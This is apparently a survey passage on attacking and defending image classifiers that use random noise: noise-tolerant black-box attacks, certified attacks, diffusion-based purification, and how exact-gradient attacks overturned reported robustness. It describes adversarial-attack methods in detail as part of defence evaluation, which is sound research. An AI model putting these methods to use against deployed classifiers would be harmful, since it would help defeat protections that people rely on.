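PopSkipJump replaces HopSkipJump's binary search with one that tolerates random errors in the model's answers. It assumes that the probability of the correct label follows an S-shaped curve along the line being searched, and keeps updating its estimates of the curve's centre, the curve's steepness and the rate of random errors. It always queries the point whose answer should improve these estimates most. The attack then calculates how many queries the direction step needs to match the accuracy it would have without noise.

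On MNIST with 10% of labels swapped, PopSkipJump found perturbations as small as those found without noise, using about 1.4 times as many queries as HopSkipJump. Taking the majority of three repeated answers used over twice as many queries as PopSkipJump and produced perturbations twice as long. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues report that the published random defences they tested add almost no robustness to label-only attacks. PopSkipJump uses more queries as noise increases, so a strict query limit could still stop it.

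Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, turn the certificate round and use it to guarantee wrong answers:

1. Find an image x′ whose noisy copies mostly get wrong labels. Submit a batch of them, count the wrong labels and compute a Clopper–Pearson lower bound p_low on their share.
2. Choose a success rate p to guarantee. By the same argument as in the certificate, the attacker can move x′ by up to σ(Φ⁻¹(p_low) − Φ⁻¹(p)) towards the original, and a noisy copy will still get a wrong label with probability at least p. Here σ is the attacker's noise level.
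3. Repeat until p_low is close to p, then submit noisy copies of x′.

Random answers do little harm to this attack, because it already measures a share of wrong labels and doesn't rely on any single answer.

Hong and colleagues report that 87.2% of CIFAR-10 test samples were provably misclassified, with a guaranteed success rate of 90%, on a network trained for smoothing with noise at σ = 0.25. But the network did not vote over noisy copies, and the attack had no fixed perturbation budget. Its images were on average 16.07 from the originals in ℓ2, about nine times the distance produced by changing every value by 8/255. The attack used about 34 batches of 1,000 queries per image.

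The attack is still relevant to one-vote smoothing because the attacker's noise also had σ = 0.25. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, a noisy copy of x′ sent to the bare network gets the same distribution of labels as x′ would get from a one-vote classifier. However, x′ was on average 11.84 (47σ) from the original. Hong and colleagues infer that smoothing at σ = 0.25 can have a certified accuracy of at most 12.8%, but that limit holds only at distances like these, far beyond the 0.95 that 100,000 unanimous votes can certify.

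Noise training in fact made their attack harder. Without it, the average distance to x′ was 2.34 and the attack needed 14 batches.

Their test of Qin and colleagues' defence on ImageNet is more relevant to a single noisy pass. With σ = 0.02 and at most 1,000 queries, the noise lowered the average success rate of existing attacks from 69% to 25%. One version of the new attack reduced the network's accuracy from 67% to zero with about 600 queries, but its perturbations averaged 32 in length. Another version, which got its starting point from a separate network trained on ImageNet, left 1.7% accuracy with about 150 queries and an average length of 14. Both lengths are well above the budget of 5 in Byun and colleagues' tests, so these results don't show that small noise fails within that budget.

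### When the noise gives real protection

The benefit of noise is clearest when the attacker can submit only a few thousand queries, can't build a similar model, and doesn't combine repeated answers. Noise alone doesn't guarantee any of these conditions.

The service has to impose the query limit itself. Chen and colleagues mention that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute in 2019. At that rate, Byun and colleagues' longest attack, which used 200,000 queries, would take less than two hours.

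An attacker can compute gradients without querying the target by using a surrogate model, which is a network of their own that behaves like the target. Byun and colleagues don't expect small noise to stop perturbations made this way. In their tests, noise alone was not an effective defence against an attack that combines surrogate gradients with queries. Combining the noise with adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 42%.

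Fixing the noise would stop the attacker from averaging repeated answers and from resubmitting an image until one answer is wrong. But it would also make the classifier deterministic, so an ordinary binary search would work again.

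## Adding noise once and then denoising

The certificate needs heavy noise, which makes images hard to classify. A defender can reduce this problem by denoising each noisy copy before the classifier labels it. Diffusion models are well suited to this because they learn to generate images by removing noise. The defender can put a pretrained diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier without retraining either.

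### Denoised smoothing and purification

A diffusion model works with a series of noise levels, often 1,000 of them. At level t, a picture x has become

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · η, where η ~ N(0, I)

and ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 at the first level to almost 0 at the last. Dividing by √ᾱ_t gives x plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation √((1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t). Each σ therefore has a matching level, and the diffusion model can treat a smoothed classifier's noisy copy as one of its own half-finished pictures.

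Carlini and colleagues used this match in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022). As *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* describes their method, the network estimates the noise in x_t once, the defender subtracts the estimate, and an ordinary classifier labels the result:

x̂ = ( x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · estimated noise ) / √ᾱ_t

This method is called denoised smoothing. The denoiser and the classifier together serve as f, and since the theorem of Cohen and colleagues holds for any f, the certificate still applies unchanged. It needs the same number of votes, but each vote now includes a pass through the diffusion network.

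Purification uses the same components, but its robustness claims are only empirical. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues also published in 2022, adds noise once, removes it over dozens of small steps and classifies the result once. Everything after the first step depends on the image only through its noisy copy, so DiffPure is a one-vote classifier with an elaborate f, and the earlier lower bound on one-vote accuracy applies.

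That bound is very low here. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) often adds noise up to level 100, which is σ ≈ 0.17 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, assuming the diffusion model uses values from −1 to 1, as is usual. If one purification gives the right label on 90% of unattacked CIFAR-10 images, the bound guarantees about 5% accuracy under an ℓ2 attack of length 0.5, and practically nothing under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Evidence of higher accuracy under attack has to come from running attacks, and the early attacks on purifiers were weak.

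### Why the gradient is hard to get

An attacker with the weights has to differentiate through the whole chain of denoising steps. PGD with 100 steps and m = 20 takes 2,000 gradients per image, so if each purification has 100 denoising steps, the attack needs 200,000 backward passes through the diffusion network. Memory is the first obstacle, because ordinary back-propagation holds the intermediate results of all the denoising steps at once. Lee and Kim could fit at most 20 denoising steps into 40 gigabytes.

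The crudest workaround is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the purifier forwards as usual but computes the gradient as if the purifier's output equalled its input. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds that this works tolerably for blurring and JPEG compression, which stay close to the original image. Diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes even to clean images, so the approximate gradient points in the wrong direction.

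Lee and Kim show how misleading this can be with GDMP, a purifier that can steer its denoising back towards the input to preserve the content. They attacked three versions on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255:

| Guidance used by GDMP | Accuracy under BPDA | Accuracy with gradients through the denoising |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 38% |
| Squared pixel difference | 76% | 24% |
| Structural similarity | 74% | 7% |

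The three appear similarly robust under BPDA. Attacks with more accurate gradients show that guidance makes the purifier much weaker, presumably because guidance gives the attacked image a second way to affect the output.

The DiffPure paper used the adjoint method instead. This method treats denoising as a differential equation and solves a second equation backwards to recover the gradient, so it needs little memory. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. On SODEF, a different defence that also solves a differential equation, an attack with adjoint gradients left 58% accuracy, compared with 54% for the bare classifier. Exact back-propagation left 49%, so SODEF was less robust than the bare classifier.

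Lee and Kim propose a surrogate process that removes the same total noise in fewer steps, for instance five, and they back-propagate through those steps. This gives the exact gradient of the surrogate, which approximates the gradient of the original, longer process.

Checkpointing avoids the approximation. The attacker stores only the picture and the noise between denoising steps, then works backwards, recomputing one step at a time. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* uses this method, which keeps graphics memory constant but takes about twice the computing time. Its gradients match those from ordinary back-propagation to about one part in a million.

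Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) report in *DiffBreak* that every earlier checkpointing implementation they examined had faults. Rounding could make the backward pass call the denoiser at slightly different noise levels from the forward pass. Guided purifiers caused further problems, because the attacker has to backpropagate through the extra path from the input through the guidance and replay the same noise. An attack with any of these faults still runs and produces a robustness figure.

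Many samplers also add a little fresh noise after each denoising step, so one gradient depends on dozens of random draws. Lee and Kim compared such a sampler, DDPM, with DDIM, which normally adds none. With noise up to level 100, accuracy under attack was 45% for DDPM and 37% for DDIM. At level 200, it was 50% for DDPM and 51% for DDIM. The extra noise may have helped a little at level 100, but it had no measurable benefit at level 200.

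Averaging gradients accounts for all these random draws together, but each attack sample requires a complete purification, which tempts evaluators to use very few. Kassis and colleagues note that standard attack software purified the samples one after another. Their version purifies them in parallel and can use up to 128 samples on CIFAR-10.

### DiffPure's accuracy from 2022 to 2026

All the figures below are for CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and the same type of classifier, a 28-layer network called WideResNet-28-10.

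| Test of DiffPure | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| As first reported (2022) | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 71% |
| Surrogate gradients (2023) | PGD, 200 steps, m = 20 | 47% |
| Exact gradients, one purification (2026) | PGD, 100 steps, m = 20 | 44% |
| Exact gradients, fifty purifications (2026) | PGD, 100 steps, m = 20 | 42% |

Most of the fall came in 2023. Each of the later tests used about 500 images, so the three-point difference between surrogate and exact gradients is within sampling error. For this purifier, the surrogate seems to have worked nearly as well as exact gradients.

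Part of the drop in accuracy in 2023 came from the choice of attack. With the same surrogate gradients, accuracy was 64% under AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks, and 47% under PGD, so Lee and Kim recommended PGD. Later work casts doubt on that advice. In the MEFA tests, AutoAttack's adaptive-step version of PGD performed about as well as plain PGD when both used exact gradients and 20 samples. Kassis and colleagues also found AutoAttack very effective after correcting the gradients. AutoAttack's weaker results in 2023 probably had more to do with how people ran it than with the attacks in it.

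*ADBM* (2024) criticises the tests in between because the surrogate attack did not compute the full gradient, and an early checkpointing attack by Chen and colleagues (2023) did but used too few steps or noise samples. Even with the correct gradient, a test of any noisy defence can be weak if it uses too few of either.

On ImageNet, with a smaller budget of 4/255, a 50-step MEFA attack with m = 20 reduced DiffPure's accuracy on one purification to 24% with a ResNet-50 classifier, compared with the 41% its designers reported. With a wider classifier, accuracy fell from 44% to 33%. These tests used 100 images, so each result could be off by about nine points.

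The largest drop in accuracy was in a different purifier, the energy-based model from *Stochastic Security*, which takes 1,500 noisy steps to make an image look more natural. Its designers reported 55% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA with averaged gradients, but an attack using exact gradients reduced this to 6%. The original test overestimated the model's accuracy because averaging many wrong gradients does not correct them. Mitch Hill, one of the purifier's designers, is also an author of the new attack.

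The 6% result is for a retrained purifier with smoother activation functions. The change was probably necessary because each purification step already follows a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives, and these are zero almost everywhere in a piecewise linear network. The two versions scored similarly under BPDA (50% for the smooth one and 54% for the original), but nobody has shown that the original would fall as far under the new test.

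Purifiers add noise to make attacked and clean images hard to tell apart, then use a diffusion model to pull both back towards natural pictures. Kassis and colleagues argue that this fails because the denoiser is itself a trained network and can be fooled like any other. They prove that an attack which back-propagates through the purifier optimises the whole denoising path, steering it towards pictures that the classifier gets wrong. The theorem doesn't establish how far an attacker can steer with a perturbation of a given size, so that part of the argument rests on the accuracy figures. *Shared Vulnerabilities* offers some further support. It maps how purifiers respond to small changes, and it found that they seldom restored the original response and more often smoothed or redirected the perturbation.

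### Scoring by one purification or by many

A purifier that runs once gives random answers. Evaluators have scored it in three ways: by purifying each finished adversarial image once, by averaging the classifier's outputs over many purifications, or by counting the attack as successful if any of several purifications leads to an error.

One draw per image is enough for a large test set, as it is with plain noise, so Kassis and colleagues go too far when they call the first method statistically invalid. Their criticism does hold for single images and small test sets. In the MEFA paper, three trials on the same 60 images gave 48%, 57% and 58% when scored with one purification, and between 55% and 58% when scored with fifty.

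Using fifty purifications instead of one, however, means evaluating a different system. Under exact ℓ∞ attacks, this change lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 44% to 42%. Under BPDA it raised accuracy from 80% to 86%, and under an exact ℓ2 attack of length 0.5 from 70% to 78%. As with plain noise, voting favours the label that single runs produce most often. A defender who tests with BPDA would conclude that extra purifications improve robustness, although they do not improve it against a good ℓ∞ attack.

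The third scoring method suits an attacker who can resubmit, and it produces much lower robustness figures. Kassis and colleagues report that robustness fell below 17.19% with this method and corrected gradients. That figure isn't comparable to the 42% in the table, because this method counts a single unlucky noise draw as a defeat.

Attacks can also overstate their success. If an attack checks its image at each of 100 steps and stops at the first error, an unaltered image that the purifier gets right 99% of the time will be counted as a successful attack in 63% of runs. *DiffAttack* (2023) computed gradients segment by segment to save memory and added a loss that disturbs the intermediate images. It reported 47% accuracy for DiffPure. The MEFA paper reran the attack, purified the saved images afresh, and measured 55% accuracy with one purification and 62% with fifty. It attributes the lower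 original figure to recording success at the first misclassified draw.

Kassis and colleagues propose a majority vote over several purified copies as a better defence, and find that it keeps partial robustness against norm-bounded attacks. This is consistent with the small loss from voting in the MEFA tests, because they compare the vote with a score that counts the worst of several draws, and a vote is bound to look good by that comparison. They then reduced the vote's robustness to about 0% with perturbations that vary slowly across the picture and change many neighbouring pixels together. That attack limits visible change in a different way from an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget, so its success doesn't change the estimate of the vote's robustness at 8/255.

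### Replies from the defenders

Lee and Kim responded to their own attack with a purifier that adds noise and denoises eight times, with less noise in the early rounds than at the end, and combines ten such runs. Its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 56%, compared with 47% for DiffPure. Each prediction takes 4,700 passes through the diffusion network, so this is hardly few-sample smoothing. The attack used surrogate gradients, and exact gradients might lower the 56% figure. An adversarially trained classifier with no purifier had 66% accuracy under PGD.

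Putting a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier lowered its accuracy. One such network had 69% accuracy on its own, 58% behind a purifier at noise level 100, and 53% at level 200.

In 2024, Liu and colleagues traced most of the robustness of purifiers to randomness. They responded by training the diffusion model on attacked images, reshaping each perturbation to look more like Gaussian noise so that the model can learn to remove it. They report improvements across several diffusion methods and attacks. Their approach sensibly aims for robustness that would survive an attacker who knew the noise.

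A newer line of work replaces the fixed denoising path with optimisation. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, start from the attacked image and repeatedly add light and heavy noise to separate copies, denoise both, and combine the results into a target:

target = heavy result + γ · (light result − heavy result)

The image then moves a little towards the target. γ sets the balance between the heavily noised copy, which has lost more of the attack, and the lightly noised one, which has kept more of the detail. Without any training on attacks, the method improves on earlier purifiers under ℓ∞ attacks, but ℓ2 attacks remain harder for it. Wesego and Rooshenas warn that an attacker must also differentiate through this inner optimisation, and that leaving out the higher-order gradients makes the defence look much more robust than it is. This makes their defence harder to test than DiffPure,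 which itself took years to test properly.

*NADD* (2026) is closer to the low-compute approach because it runs the diffusion model once, whereas one competitor runs it eight times. It follows Lee and Kim's protocol with m = 20.

Some papers still use weaker tests. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) averages gradients over the whole random pipeline but uses BPDA for the backward pass, so its results may be weak evidence of how well the defence resists an attacker with exact gradients. It also leaves one rival purifier out of the adaptive test because three diffusion passes per evaluation took too long.

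A weak attack is more informative when it succeeds. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that read web-shop pages. With plain Gaussian noise and no denoiser, accuracy was 40% against an attacker unaware of the noise. Accuracy was 12%, on 60 pages, against an attacker who averaged gradients over only two noise draws per step and kept the most damaging of several perturbations.

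### Certificates for purifiers that look at the input again

DiffPure sees the image once, through noise. A guided purifier goes back to the image at every step, and each look can leak more of the perturbation, so the ordinary certificate no longer covers it. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, worked out what repeated looks cost. If the defence looks k times, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviations σ₁, …, σₖ, the radius is the same as for a single look with

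σ = 1 / √( 1/σ₁² + … + 1/σₖ² )

For the certificate, two noisy copies of the image at σ = 0.71 are equivalent to one at σ = 0.5, which is also the noise that would remain after averaging the two copies optimally. The proof comes from differential privacy and holds even if the way the defence processes each copy depends on the earlier ones, so adapting to the image doesn't reduce the certified radius.

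Lyu and colleagues process the image in two steps. The first produces a mask that dims irrelevant pixels, and the second processes the masked image. An ℓ∞ attacker can do less damage through dimmed pixels, so the second step needs less noise. For example, if the mask keeps a quarter of the pixels and blacks out the rest, half the standard deviation gives the same protection. On a face dataset where the task was to tell whether the mouth was slightly open, certified accuracy against perturbations of about 1/255 rose from 45% to 79%. On ImageNet, where the useful pixels are less concentrated, it rose from 49% to 51% against perturbations a quarter as large. The method doesn't help against ℓ2 attacks.

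The CIFAR-10 experiments used 100 samples to choose each label and 50,000 to certify it, with a failure rate of 0.05. Each image took about 26 seconds, compared with 12 for ordinary smoothing.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, a 2025 workshop paper, extends the idea to guided diffusion. Its method starts from pure noise and denoises in 20 steps. Each step pulls the predicted picture part of the way towards the input, then adds fresh noise. Each pull counts as a noisy observation of the input. The algorithm tracks these observations for each pixel and stops using the input once they are together equivalent to a single observation with the chosen noise level σ. On 250 ImageNet pictures at σ = 2.0, the best version certified 32% at radius 0, compared with 27% for one-shot denoising, a difference of 13 pictures. At σ = 1.0, one-shot denoising did slightly better.

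These certificates still depend on counting labels, so the number of runs limits the radius they can certify, even when every run gives the same label. Certifying a radius of 3σ at α = 0.001 takes at least 5,114 complete runs, or more than 100,000 denoising steps at 20 steps per run.

The one-vote bound applies to a single run of a guided purifier of this kind, where σ is the effective noise level of all its views of the input combined. If one run at σ = 1.0 labels 70% of unattacked images correctly, it labels at least 51% correctly after any ℓ2 attack of length 0.5, provided the attacker can't predict the noise.
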